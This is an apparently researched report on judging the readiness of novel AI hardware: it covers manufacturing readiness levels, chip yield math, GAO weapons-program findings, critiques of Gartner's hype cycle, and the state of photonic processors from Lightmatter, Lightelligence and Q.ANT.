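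As with TRLs, an assessor who wants a single number should take the lowest, but the list of gaps behind it matters more. Honeywell, which built its own assessment tool from an early version of the scale, told GAO that the main benefit was a sound plan for closing the gaps before the next stage.

### Yield

The yield criteria, which belong to the process capability thread, become stricter at higher MRLs. At MRL 3 the maker needs only a first estimate, based on experiments or the state of the art. By MRL 5 it has set target yields for the pilot line and for later production, and at MRL 6 it compares them with prototype results. The pilot line has to meet its target at MRL 8, low-rate production at MRL 9 and full-rate production at MRL 10.

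The simplest model of chip yield assumes that fatal defects, such as dust particles, land on the wafer at random. If a chip has area *A* and the wafer has an average of *D* defects per unit of area, the average chip has *A* × *D* defects. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of random, independent events, the probability that a chip has none is

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

A chip of 4 square centimeters at 0.3 defects per square centimeter yields exp(−4 × 0.3), or 30 percent. If the foundry reduces the defect density to 0.1, the yield rises to 67 percent. At the original density, a chip of 1 square centimeter yields 74 percent, so a designer who splits the large chip into four and discards the faulty pieces before assembly wastes much less silicon. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips free of defects than the formula predicts. Makers of digital processors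 also switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip.

Analog and optical chips have an additional problem. A digital circuit only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, so it tolerates small variations between transistors. In an analog array, a slightly wrong width or thickness changes the result of the multiplication. If all *N* elements of an array must be within tolerance, and each is so with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

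*Y* = *p*^*N*

A 64 by 64 array has 4,096 elements. If the probability *p* that each element works is 0.9999, the yield is 66 percent, but if *p* is 0.999, the yield is under 2 percent. A laboratory that finds one bad element in a thousand tested could reasonably consider its process good, but a factory using the same process would discard about 98 of every 100 arrays.

Calibration can rescue many of them. After production, the maker measures each element and stores a correction, such as a voltage that shifts a modulator back to its intended setting. This raises *p* by widening the range of errors the chip can tolerate. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and an uncorrected array works only if every element is within three standard deviations of its target. Then *p* is 0.9973, and about one array in 64,000 works. If calibration extends the acceptable range to four standard deviations,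 *p* rises to 0.99994 and the yield to 77 percent. But at a hundredth of a second per element, calibrating one array would occupy a test machine for 41 seconds, and the maker or user must repeat the work if the elements drift with heat or age.

Spare elements are another remedy. Suppose the designer adds *s* spare rows to an array that needs *R* rows, and each row is faulty with probability *q*. The array works if no more than *s* of its *R* + *s* rows are faulty:

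*Y* = Σ C(*R* + *s*, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*R* + *s* − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *s*

Here C(*R* + *s*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *R* + *s* rows. With 64 elements per row and *p* = 0.999, about 6.2 percent of rows are faulty. Eight spare rows would raise the yield of the 64-row array from under 2 percent to about 97 percent, but they would add 12.5 percent to the array area and require switches to bypass bad rows. In an optical chip, each switch also loses some light.

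The last two formulas assume that faults occur independently, which is often untrue. If the silicon layer on a wafer is slightly too thick, every element on it shifts in the same direction. Spare rows don't help, because they have the same fault, but a single calibration may correct the whole array. An assessor should therefore ask for measured yields from several wafers and several production runs, and treat a calculated yield as a target.

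Each later stage reduces the yield. If 67 percent of the optical chips are free of defects, 90 percent of those calibrate successfully, 70 percent survive packaging and 90 percent of the finished cards pass the final test, then 38 percent of the cards the maker started will work. At $2,000 per attempt, each working card costs about $5,300 if the maker finds faults only at the end. Early tests reduce this waste, which is why the quality thread covers them.

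### Standard processes, new materials and one-off machines

A chip designed for a standard foundry process starts with evidence from other products. The foundry has already installed its machines, trained its operators, approved its wafer suppliers and measured its defects. The MRL 5 criteria for materials accept a material that someone has already produced for a similar use. A new optical chip made entirely from components in a foundry's design kit may therefore reach MRL 5 under materials and facilities before the first wafer is finished. The product as a whole will probably start lower, at about MRL 3 or 4, because packaging and testing are specific to the design.

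If the modulators instead need a film that no foundry deposits, the developer starts at MRL 1 or 2. It has to show that the film is uniform across a wafer, find someone to supply it in quantity, and persuade a foundry to run the material on shared machines, where it might contaminate other customers' chips. This can take years even for a large company. GAO describes how GE Healthcare began laboratory work in 2001 on a new material that converts X-rays into light for medical scanners. The company tested thousands of alternatives, weighing how easily it could make each one against how well it performed. It then built two pilot plants, both larger than the laboratory setup, and a full-scale factory that was ready 18 months before the product's launch.

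One-off machines can reach a high TRL without much manufacturing readiness. The Department of Defense notes that ships and spacecraft cost too much for a separate prototype, so the builder tests the first unit and the customer then puts it into service. Similarly, if physicists wired a quantum computer by hand in a laboratory and customers then relied on it for a year, it would be at TRL 9 for the calculations they ran. Its MRL could still be 4, because a second machine would need the same physicists and just as much handwork. One machine might be enough for a use such as code breaking, so a low MRL would not rule out that risk. Serving an AI model to millions of people takes many machines, so the MRL limits how soon the hardware could be used for that.

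### The example card at MRL 4

Suppose the maker of the photonic card has its optical chips made in a standard foundry process and buys lasers already on the market. It has confirmed with prototype cards that the materials are suitable, so the materials thread is at MRL 6. Seven other threads are at MRL 5. For instance, the maker has identified capable packaging companies, built a cost model from its prototype parts, and listed the skills factory staff would need.

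The process capability and control thread is at MRL 4, which limits the whole card to MRL 4. Engineers align each laser with its optical chip by hand in a laboratory, watching the signal and adjusting the laser until enough light gets through. They have attempted 40 cards, of which 12 work. The maker has compared its production steps with similar ones elsewhere, as MRL 4 requires. MRL 5 also requires target yields for a pilot line and a factory, which the maker has not set.

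A yield of 12 in 40 is 30 percent, but with so few cards, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 45 percent. That range applies only to cards aligned by these engineers. A machine might align the parts more consistently, or it might fail on small differences that a person would notice and correct.

MITRE's *Manufacturing Readiness Level (MRL)* (2025) lists activities for MRL 5 such as a manufacturing strategy and a demonstration in a production-relevant environment. Here, the maker could have a packaging company attach a few hundred lasers on shop-floor equipment, record every failure, and use the results to set its targets.

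MRL 5 normally requires at least TRL 5, but the card is at TRL 4 because of its compiler. A factory doesn't build compilers, so an assessor could reasonably use the lowest TRL among the hardware parts, which is 5. However, running the first complete model on a real board might show that the optical chip needs changes. The maker would then have to order new chips and measure their yield again, so paying for a large pilot line before that test would be risky.

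### What GAO found in weapons programs

The main evidence for rating production separately comes from GAO's 2010 study. Between January 2009 and February 2010, GAO analyzed cost data for major weapons programs and examined four with known problems: an air-launched missile, a missile interceptor, a catapult for aircraft carriers and a helicopter upgrade. For comparison, it studied two programs that had met their cost and schedule targets and visited five companies, including GE Aviation, Honeywell and Toyota.

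Among programs that had entered production since 2000, nearly two-thirds reported that average unit cost had grown by more than 5 percent after the decision to start production. For 32 percent, it had grown by at least 11 percent. More than half of the programs then in production had been delayed after that decision. In the four troubled programs, the auditors blamed neglect of manufacturing during planning and design, weak management of suppliers, and a workforce that knew too little about production.

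The interceptor shows what can happen when production starts early. Engineers built the first batches by hand, so the finished vehicles differed from one another and would be hard to refurbish. The contractor's assembly workers had trained on a fast production line for tactical missiles and lacked training in clean-room work. Staff turnover was high, and the contractor had to refit the plant late in development. A startup that passes its hand-aligned photonic cards to an outside factory could have similar problems.

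GAO also found that the Pentagon's existing reviews covered little about production. The checklist for preliminary design reviews had 759 questions, of which 27 dealt with core manufacturing issues, while the MRL 6 checklist had 169 such questions. Among early users, the Army said that MRLs and other initiatives had contributed to $426 million in benefits across seven programs. The Air Force reported $65 million in savings after it replaced a manual drilling process and took the new technology from MRL 4 to MRL 9.

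The savings are the services' own estimates, and GAO had no comparison group without MRLs. GAO also chose its case studies because it already knew their outcomes, and chose some of the companies because they had won manufacturing awards. The study is good evidence that unresolved production problems are expensive, but weaker evidence that assigning an MRL prevents them.

### A weapons scale applied to chips

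The scale's maintainers intend it for more than weapons. According to DoD ManTech's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Working Group*, industry is the main user, and the method has proved applicable in many manufacturing sectors. iNEMI's *Common Definitions of Manufacturing and Technology Readiness Levels* (2023) adapts the definitions for the electronics industry. But several assumptions carried over from weapons programs don't suit commercial chips.

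The levels are based on production growing in stages, from a laboratory to a pilot line and then to low and full rates, but a foundry may make a customer's first test chip on the same machines that later make millions. The chip can therefore come from a production line while its package comes from a laboratory bench, and a single MRL does not show the difference. *Advanced Manufacturing Update* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also notes that different organizations deal with different MRLs and that scaling up often needs expensive facilities. A card maker with an excellent design may still have to wait for a packaging company to build a new line.

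Full-rate production of a weapon can also be far too slow for a data center operator's needs. The production goal for the Air Force's Reaper drone was two aircraft a month, and a contractor could reach MRL 10 at that rate. A maker of AI chips could likewise claim MRL 10 for a product that sells a few hundred units a year. The claim might be correct, but the same product might be at MRL 6 or 7 for production of 20,000 cards a year, since nobody would have tried manufacturing it at that volume.

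Chip makers also need to know their yield earlier than the MRL scale requires. In 2010, GAO found that leading companies brought critical processes under statistical control before they decided to start production, while the MRL criteria didn't require this until MRL 9, after the decision. A weapons buyer may pay for the rework caused by this delay, but a company selling AI cards at a fixed price would have to pay for it itself and might go out of business.

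The scale compares cost with the program's own target, but a commercial chip also has to compete with the next generation of GPUs. A card could meet every MRL 10 criterion and still not sell. For this reason, the National Academies' *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) treats market readiness and user adoption as separate conditions.

Outsiders will also struggle to check a commercial MRL. The Pentagon can require access to production data in its contracts, but foundries keep their defect densities confidential and startups rarely publish their yields. Policymakers usually have to infer the level from what they can see. For this purpose, MITRE's 2026 guide classes a feasibility analysis as an early signal, pilot-scale production as moderate evidence, and delivery at the relevant scale, cost and schedule as strong evidence. By that standard, announcing a foundry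 partnership is at most an early signal. Delivering several thousand cards to different customers at a stable price would be much stronger evidence, even if the maker never disclosed its yield.

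## Reading a hype-cycle position

A position on Gartner's hype cycle, unlike a TRL or an MRL, summarizes analysts' opinions about how much people expect of a technology and how close it is to widespread use. Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the curve in 1995, and by 2018 the firm had more than 100 versions for different industries and fields of technology.

### The five phases

Every curve has the same shape, which Gartner divides into five phases:

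| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger | A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | A few successes get attention, often alongside many failures |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Trials disappoint, interest fades, and some producers fail |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Companies learn where the technology helps, and improved products appear |
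| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream adoption begins to take off |

The vertical axis is now labeled "expectations" and doesn't measure performance. Gartner (2003) labeled it "visibility" and attributed the first part of the curve mainly to media speculation. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Deep Technologies, 2024* (2024) says analysts draw on research, surveys, and conversations with technology suppliers and Gartner's clients. A press release reprinted by Hypergrid Business as *Gartner's 2010 Hype Cycle Special Report Evaluates Maturity of 1,800 Technologies* (2010) adds that each phase has its own indicators of market, investment and adoption activity. Visibility, expectations and these indicators can all rise before a device has passed any demanding test.

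A technology can also be more mature than its position suggests. Gartner's 2018 curve for emerging technologies included neural-network ASICs, which are digital chips designed only to run neural networks. ITmedia's Japanese summary, *ガートナー「先進テクノロジのハイプ・サイクル2018」公表* (2018), lists them in the Innovation Trigger phase, when there is often no usable product. But Google had already been running such chips, called TPUs, in its data centers for about three years, so they were at TRL 9 for Google's own workloads.

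A hype-cycle position also covers a whole category. "Photonic computing" gets one point on the curve, so the example card would have the same position as any competing product, even one that is much better or worse.

### Years to the plateau

Gartner marks each technology with an estimate of how long it will take to reach the plateau. A chart from Gartner (2026) uses four bands: less than two years, two to five, five to ten, and more than ten. The band is a separate judgment from the position. In 2018, neural-network ASICs and quantum computing were both in the first phase, but CIO Dive (2018) reported a band of two to five years for the ASICs and five to ten for quantum computing.

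The plateau is the start of mainstream adoption, which may not be the event that matters to policymakers. One AI developer could fill a data center with photonic cards years before most companies bought any. A technology could also become mainstream for another use, such as chemistry, without ever running a large AI model.

Gartner also says an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, which is hard to reconcile with the band on its charts for technologies more than ten years from the plateau.

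### How analysts place a technology

Because the curve has a fixed shape, an analyst who chooses a point along it also chooses the level of expectations. If expectations of a technology rose steadily for fifteen years without a crash, no point on the curve would describe it correctly.

Technologies can also move backwards. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that cloud AI services fell from the Slope of Enlightenment in 2023 to the trough in 2024. Gartner attributed this to the arrival of many new generative AI services and to customers' problems with capacity, reliability and cost. That is a reasonable description of the market, but the category no longer contained the same products, so a comparison of positions from two different years may not track the same technology.

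### Do technologies follow the curve?

In the earliest of the main tests, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined the curves Gartner published for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of the technologies (tidal power, solar panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's positions with the number of news articles and online searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and recommended that Gartner base its placements on a mathematical model.

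Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within other models of how technologies develop, without assuming that the hype cycle is correct. Steinert worked on both papers, and both relied on Gartner's records, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

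Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked at a wider range of technologies. He searched for a retrospective of Gartner's annual curves for emerging technologies, found nothing useful and wrote one himself, according to Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a summary by his firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well."

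*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extends Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and the newspaper's own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. Cloud computing and solar power became widely used without a boom and bust, while carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers drew early excitement, lost it and have not recovered. The article gives no sample size and quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who warns that such "vibe-based data" can't settle much.

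In the blog post *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, Dahlen (2025) says that 31 percent of technologies at the peak eventually reach mainstream adoption, and that these take more than seven years on average to get there from the peak. Dahlen doesn't describe a sample or method, so the figures are weak evidence, though they support the same conclusion as The Economist's.

Counts based on Gartner's charts may understate how many technologies follow the curve. Gartner (2018) chose the 35 entries on that year's emerging-technologies curve from more than 2,000 candidates. A technology may disappear from the chart because the analysts needed the space, renamed it or moved it to a more specialized curve. Even so, a fifth is far below what the curve's shape suggests, and adjusting for some of these disappearances would probably not make the full cycle typical.

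### What Gartner and its defenders say

Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes Fenn as saying the curve was "really an observation" of enthusiasm followed by disappointment. Gartner acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way". These statements are compatible with the counts, but a curve described this way is of little use for predicting what any one technology will do. Gartner made a stronger claim in 2003, when it wrote that the hype cycle sets the expectation that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment.

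Defenders of the hype cycle can point to a 1999 curve for e-business that, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, correctly predicted both the dot-com crash of 2001 and the later return of online business as an ordinary activity. The article distinguishes this kind of curve, which follows one topic through time, from the more common kind, which compares many technologies at one moment. The example has some force, since the prediction would have been useful to investors in 1999. But Gartner has published a great many curves, and one success chosen afterwards doesn't show how often they are right.

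Gartner markets the hype cycle as an "objective map", but in the legal notice on the same page it describes its publications as opinions that readers should not treat as statements of fact. A technology's position on the cycle is therefore better read as Gartner's opinion than as an objective finding.

### Where the new hardware has stood

Gartner reserves its full hype-cycle research for paying clients, so the public record has gaps. Its press releases show that quantum computing was on the emerging-technologies curve by 2015 (Gartner, 2015) and neuromorphic hardware by 2016 (Gartner, 2016). In 2018, Gartner described both as on track to reach the peak, but it did not name analog in-memory chips.

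The table's 2024 positions come from a weaker source, the anonymous compilation *Key Computing Technologies on the 2024–2025 Gartner Hype Cycles*, which relies largely on other people's articles about the charts.

| Year | Quantum computing | Neuromorphic hardware | Photonic computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Listed | | |
| 2016 | Listed | Listed | |
| 2018 | Innovation Trigger, 5 to 10 years | Approaching the peak | |
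| 2024 | Peak (compute curve) | Past the peak, in or near the trough (AI curve) | Innovation Trigger, more than 10 years (compute curve) |
| 2025 | | | Listed (data center curve) |

An empty cell means only that the public sources give no position. The rows are hard to compare because the early positions come from the curve for emerging technologies and the later ones from specialized curves.

If the compilation is right, quantum computing took at least six years to move from the first phase to the peak. The 2018 band implied that it would reach the plateau between 2023 and 2028, which still looked doubtful in October 2026. *'Nations and businesses have scaled spending' on quantum computing* (Dina, 2026) reports that the startup Oratomic expects to have a useful machine by 2030. *AI workloads won't run at scale on quantum hardware soon* (Davison, 2026) reports that Gartner itself predicts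 no enterprise AI workload will run at scale on quantum hardware by 2028.

Neuromorphic hardware apparently passed its peak without being widely used. By The Economist's count, most technologies in the trough never recover, although the curve's shape suggests that recovery comes next. For photonic computing, the hype cycle's band of more than ten years conflicts with the forecast in GESDA's survey that photonic hardware will be in mainstream AI use within five. Neither figure is a test result, and an assessor should not average them to settle the disagreement.

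The most recent public charts mostly concern software. Gartner (2025) highlighted AI agents, machine customers, decision intelligence and programmable money on that year's emerging-technologies curve, and the April 2026 chart covers AI agents. A photonic or neuromorphic chip does not become less ready because Gartner pays it less attention.

### How vendors use the curve

Gartner's reports name "sample vendors" as examples of companies working on a technology. Some of these companies advertise the listing. The photonic computing company Q.ANT announced in 2024 that it had been "recognized" in three hype-cycle reports. Two listed it for photonic computing, and the third, on defense, listed it only for quantum sensors, a different product. In 2025 Q.ANT again announced recognition in three reports and highlighted the one on data center infrastructure.

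Both announcements offer a free copy of a Gartner report through an online form, a common way to collect sales leads. They quote Gartner's view that photonic computing can enable energy-efficient, high-performance supercomputing, but omit the technology's phase and its years to the plateau. A reader could easily think Gartner had approved Q.ANT's processor, when the compilation puts photonic computing as a whole in the earliest phase and more than ten years from mainstream use.

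Q.ANT prints Gartner's notice that it endorses no vendor or product in its research. The 2024 announcement also calls the company a sample vendor of a "transformational" innovation, but that word describes how much photonic computing might change if it succeeds, not the quality of Q.ANT's hardware. The listing is evidence that Gartner's analysts know of the company and associate it with the field. To assign a TRL, an assessor would still need to know what Q.ANT's processors have run, and to assign an MRL, the assessor would need to know how many the company can make.

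### A rule for using a position

A hype-cycle position can be a sign that funding and claims may be inflated or about to fall. It should not change a TRL, an MRL or a date.

Near the peak, an official should examine developers' claims more closely than usual, because money is easy to raise and developers can gain by exaggerating. Plans that depend on a particular startup need the same care. According to Dina, news broke on October 8, 2026 that Oratomic had raised $475 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $1.5 billion three months earlier. Another quantum startup, Universal Quantum, announced more than $100 million the same day. Gartner also forecast that day that over half of quantum computing startups would go out of business by 2030. Neither the investments nor the forecast is a test of how well a quantum computer works, but a government that expects to buy a machine from one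 of these startups has good reason to ask how long the company's money will last and who would take over its staff and equipment if it failed.

It is a mistake to treat disappointment during the trough as a failed test. Investors may leave a field because interest rates rose or a rival product got cheaper, neither of which changes the earlier test results.

A loss of funding can delay a technology, and an estimate of its arrival should account for that delay based on direct evidence, such as a canceled pilot line or engineering layoffs. An analyst who adds a further delay because the technology has entered the trough counts the same loss of funding twice.

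## Rating photonic processors

AI data centers can use light to compute, in photonic processors, or to carry data between electronic chips, in optical links. Peddie writes in *Remember optical computing?* that the two categories "share a name but not a product". Companies already sell optical links in large quantities, but only a few computing centers are testing photonic processors, so a single rating for "photonics" would describe neither.

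### Optical links and optical arithmetic

In 2025, Huawei had 98.4 percent of China's market for optical links that join processors into one larger machine, according to Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Lightelligence, a Shanghai company, had 1.4 percent, and no other supplier sold such links at large scale. On that evidence, Huawei's links belong at or near the top of both the TRL and MRL scales.

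Lightelligence also makes photonic processors, but its revenue, 106 million yuan in 2025, comes mainly from optical links, according to InforCapital's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push*. China Daily (2026) cites an estimate that optical computing chips have less than 0.5 percent of mainland China's market for chips that run trained AI models.

The American company Lightmatter published work on a photonic processor in 2025. However, the foreword to *A New Kind of Computer*, the company's account of that work, presents the processor as a look at the future and describes connecting millions of chips as the problem to solve today. The production hardware in Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* consists of optical links.

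Optical links and photonic processors both need lasers, optical foundry processes and packaging, so a large market for links can raise a processor's MRL ratings for materials and facilities. But a link only has to deliver bits intact, so its success does not show that an optical chip can multiply accurately. Photonic quantum computers, which store quantum states in light, are a third technology and need their own rating.

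### How a photonic chip multiplies

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs (a vector) by a grid of weights (a matrix). Each output is the sum of one row's weights times the inputs:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose a row has the weights 0.5 and 0.2, and the inputs are 0.8 and 0.6. The answer should be 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52. A typical photonic chip computes it in six steps:

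1. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage.
2. A modulator uses the voltage to set the brightness of a light beam, here to 80 and 60 percent of the maximum.
3. Waveguides, which are channels for light on the chip, split each beam and send a share to every row of the matrix.
4. An adjustable optical element for each weight lets through the right fraction of the light. The first passes half of its beam, leaving 0.4, and the second passes a fifth, leaving 0.12.
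5. A photodetector at the end of the row collects all the light and produces a current proportional to the total, 0.52.
6. An amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter measures it and reports a digital number.

Brightness cannot be negative, so each row has a second detector for negative weights, and the electronics subtract one current from the other. All the rows work at once, so a processor with an *N* × *N* matrix performs *N*² multiplications in a single pass of light, with only *N* converters at each end.

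Engineers build the adjustable elements in several ways. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, examine three designs, each of which becomes harder to build as the matrix grows:

- Microring banks give each input its own color of light and use tiny rings, each tuned to one color, as weights. A typical ring offers about 1 terahertz of spectrum, and each color needs about ten times the signal's sampling rate. That leaves room for 100 inputs at a billion samples per second, but only 10 inputs at ten billion.
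- Crossbars split every beam among all the rows and put an adjustable absorber at each crossing. Only 1/*N*² of an input's light can reach any one output, which is one part in 4,096 for a 64 by 64 matrix.
- Interferometer meshes pass the light through a chain of adjustable splitters. If each splitter loses about 5 percent, then 3 percent of the light survives the 65 splitters of a 64 by 64 mesh, and 0.1 percent survives the 129 splitters of a 128 by 128 mesh. Dividing the light among the outputs weakens it further.

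### What the conversions cost

The conversions in steps 1 and 6 are necessary because the rest of the computer is digital and electronic. The model's weights and intermediate results sit in ordinary memory. Between matrix multiplications, a neural network also applies nonlinear functions, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Common optical materials respond too weakly to apply these functions easily, as Foradori, Auslender and colleagues explain in *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026). Most designs therefore convert the light to electricity after each layer and back to light for the next.

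Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated power use by simulating the optical chip together with its lasers, converters and amplifiers. By their figures, an 8-bit converter that takes a billion samples per second draws about 4 milliwatts and the amplifier behind each detector draws about 30, so each channel needs about 38 milliwatts for its two converters and amplifier.

A 64 by 64 array at that speed performs 2 × 64² × 10⁹, or 8.2 trillion, operations per second, counting each multiplication and each addition as one. Its 64 channels draw 2.4 watts, which limits the array to 3.4 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), excluding the power for the laser and the weights. If a heater drawing 2 milliwatts holds each weight in place, the 4,096 heaters add 8.2 watts and the limit falls to about 0.8 TOPS/W. The laser lowers the limit further, because lasers mounted on silicon chips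 turn only about 9 percent of their electricity into light.

A larger array spreads the conversion cost more thinly, since doubling *N* doubles the number of converters but quadruples the arithmetic. However, it also loses more light. The study's results reflect both effects:

| Design | Matrix size | Efficiency (TOPS/W) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Hermes, an analog electronic chip | 256 × 256 | 9.76 | Working chip |
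| Lightmatter's processor | 128 × 128 | 0.81 | Working chip |
| Microring banks | Up to 100 × 100 | Up to 15 | Simulation |
| Crossbars | Up to 100 × 100 | Up to 0.4 | Simulation |
| Interferometer meshes | Up to 800 × 800 | Up to 10 | Simulation |

The simulated figures are optimistic because they assume lossless waveguides, are based on only the accuracy of a digital system with 4-bit weights, and leave out the memory that feeds the chip. Microring banks exceed 10 TOPS/W only if the matrices are larger than 100 by 100, which is above the study's practical limit, and the weights need no power to hold their values. Several of the researchers work for IBM, whose electronic chip leads the working hardware, but they state their assumptions in enough detail for a rival to redo the calculation.

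The study concludes that photonics is most promising for selected parts of a calculation. The team ran the first layer of an image classifier on a photonic multiplier and the remaining layers on IBM's electronic chip. This combination classified 97.7 percent of the images correctly, about one percentage point less than a digital computer. Using photonics for only part of a calculation also limits how much faster or more efficient the whole system can become.

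### The strongest demonstrations

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two industrial processors. Lightmatter's ran general AI models. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) presented the other, Lightelligence's PACE. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who all work for Lightelligence, compare the two processors in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (Q.ANT, 2026) lists the specifications of the German company's second-generation card. A newer research chip, *LightIN*, handles much smaller matrices.

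| Processor | Matrix size | Precision | What it ran | Speed or energy | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | Four cores of 128 × 128 | 16-bit numbers with shared scales | Image classifiers, the language model BERT, Atari games | 65.5 trillion operations per second at about 80 W | Lightmatter |
| PACE, 2025 | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits | Optimization problems | 2.38 TOPS/W with laser | Lightelligence |
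| Q.ANT, second generation, 2026 | Not in the datasheet | 16-bit number format | Image classifier, image generator with 59 million parameters | 8 billion operations per second at 150 W | Q.ANT, partly at a customer's site |
| LightIN, 2026 | 4 × 4 | 6.22 bits | Small image-recognition networks | About 1.1 TOPS/W | Its developers |

Lightmatter's result is the most relevant to frontier AI because its processor ran BERT without retraining, and BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. But BERT dates from 2018, is tiny by current standards, and interprets text instead of writing long answers. Liu and colleagues put the processor's accuracy with one image classifier at 97.8 percent of what a 32-bit digital computer achieves on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small pictures.

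The processor is also only partly optical. According to Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, light distributes the inputs across the chip, but electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results.

Lightmatter got its accuracy partly from the way it represents numbers. Analog photonic hardware generally achieves no more than 7 or 8 bits of precision, as Natalino, Li and colleagues noted in *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware* (2024). Lightmatter therefore divides the numbers into blocks and scales each block by its largest value to make better use of the converters' limited range. It also amplifies the analog result before conversion and divides by the same factor afterwards, which preserves small differences but can cut off the largest values. The 16-bit formats in the table refer to the numbers entering and leaving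 the processor, not to the precision of the optical multiplication.

PACE was built for a different purpose, which is to find good solutions to problems with many interacting yes-or-no choices. Liu and colleagues report that it does this about a hundred times faster than GPUs. Each pass of light takes 3 nanoseconds. Physics World reports that the chip's inputs are lists of 64 binary values, so the result is weak evidence that it could run a language model. Lightelligence has since released PACE 2, with a 128 by 128 matrix. Its *Company Profile* describes PACE 2 as the first use of the company's technology in complex commercial models, but this is a marketing statement, not a test result.

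PACE also shows how much an efficiency figure depends on which components it includes. Foradori and colleagues give PACE's efficiency as 4.21 TOPS/W without the laser and 2.38 TOPS/W with it, so the laser uses over 40 percent of the power. They also cite 160 TOPS/W for a research processor called Taichi, but that figure covers only the chip.

University groups are working on integration as well as speed. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with nine inputs and three outputs, built into a standard server rack unit and connected to PyTorch, a common AI programming tool. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that handles both AI and optimization.

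None of these tests comes close to the depth and size of a frontier model, and errors can build up from layer to layer. *Scalable Integrated Photonic Computing* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names this buildup as one of two fundamental limits on the field. But Q.ANT says its 59-million-parameter image generator proves that the spread of errors is not a limiting factor. The test supports that conclusion for a network of that size, but a model with a thousand times as many parameters would need its own test.

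### Q.ANT's installed processors

Q.ANT has gone furthest in getting photonic processors out of the laboratory. Its cards run alongside ordinary processors at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich and at a center in Jülich. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) started a test system in August 2026. Its researchers are still working out which applications suit the hardware, according to KIT's *Turbo Computing with Light Saves Time and Energy* (2026). In November, Q.ANT's processors began pilot operation at a cloud provider, according to Darth Sahara's *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026).

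The installations are real, but the performance claims are easy to misunderstand. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reports that tests at LRZ found more than 50 times the speed in matrix multiplication and one-sixth of the energy use for typical workloads, compared with Q.ANT's own first-generation card. That card performed only 100 million operations per second at 45 watts, according to Q.ANT's *Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025). Peddie's article first presents the factor of 50 as an advantage over conventional electronics and gives the card's power as 30 watts, but Q.ANT's documents contradict both statements. An update to the article gives the correct baseline.

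The second-generation card runs at 8 billion operations per second, which makes it about 8,000 times slower than Lightmatter's prototype. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a language model needs roughly two operations for every parameter it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take the card 25 seconds per token, even at full speed. Q.ANT aims for 100 trillion operations per second by 2028, which is 12,500 times the present figure. According to Peddie, Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, acknowledges that the return on investment for running large language models is still elusive. The company concentrates on image processing, simulation and similar work instead.

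Q.ANT demonstrated a large language model running at a supercomputing conference in Chicago in November 2026. *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which an updated photonic processor worked with an AMD GPU, and software assigned selected operations to the photonic processor. The demonstration's value as evidence depends on how much of the model's arithmetic the photonic processor performed.

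### Testing a published TRL

Published TRLs for photonic computing are rare. *Photonic Computing Hardware*, an entry by the technology-forecasting company Envisioning, rates the field at TRL 4. It covers optical neural networks in general and mentions AI on local devices ("edge AI"), but names no processor, test, environment or date and lists no critical technologies. Readers therefore cannot check the rating or tell what would change it.

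The listing's level 4 happens to be a reasonable rating for today's best photonic processors, but that does not validate the listing. Level 4 is too low for Q.ANT's card in its present use, because the card has already run in working computing centers, and it may be too high for a photonic chip that exists only as a simulation.

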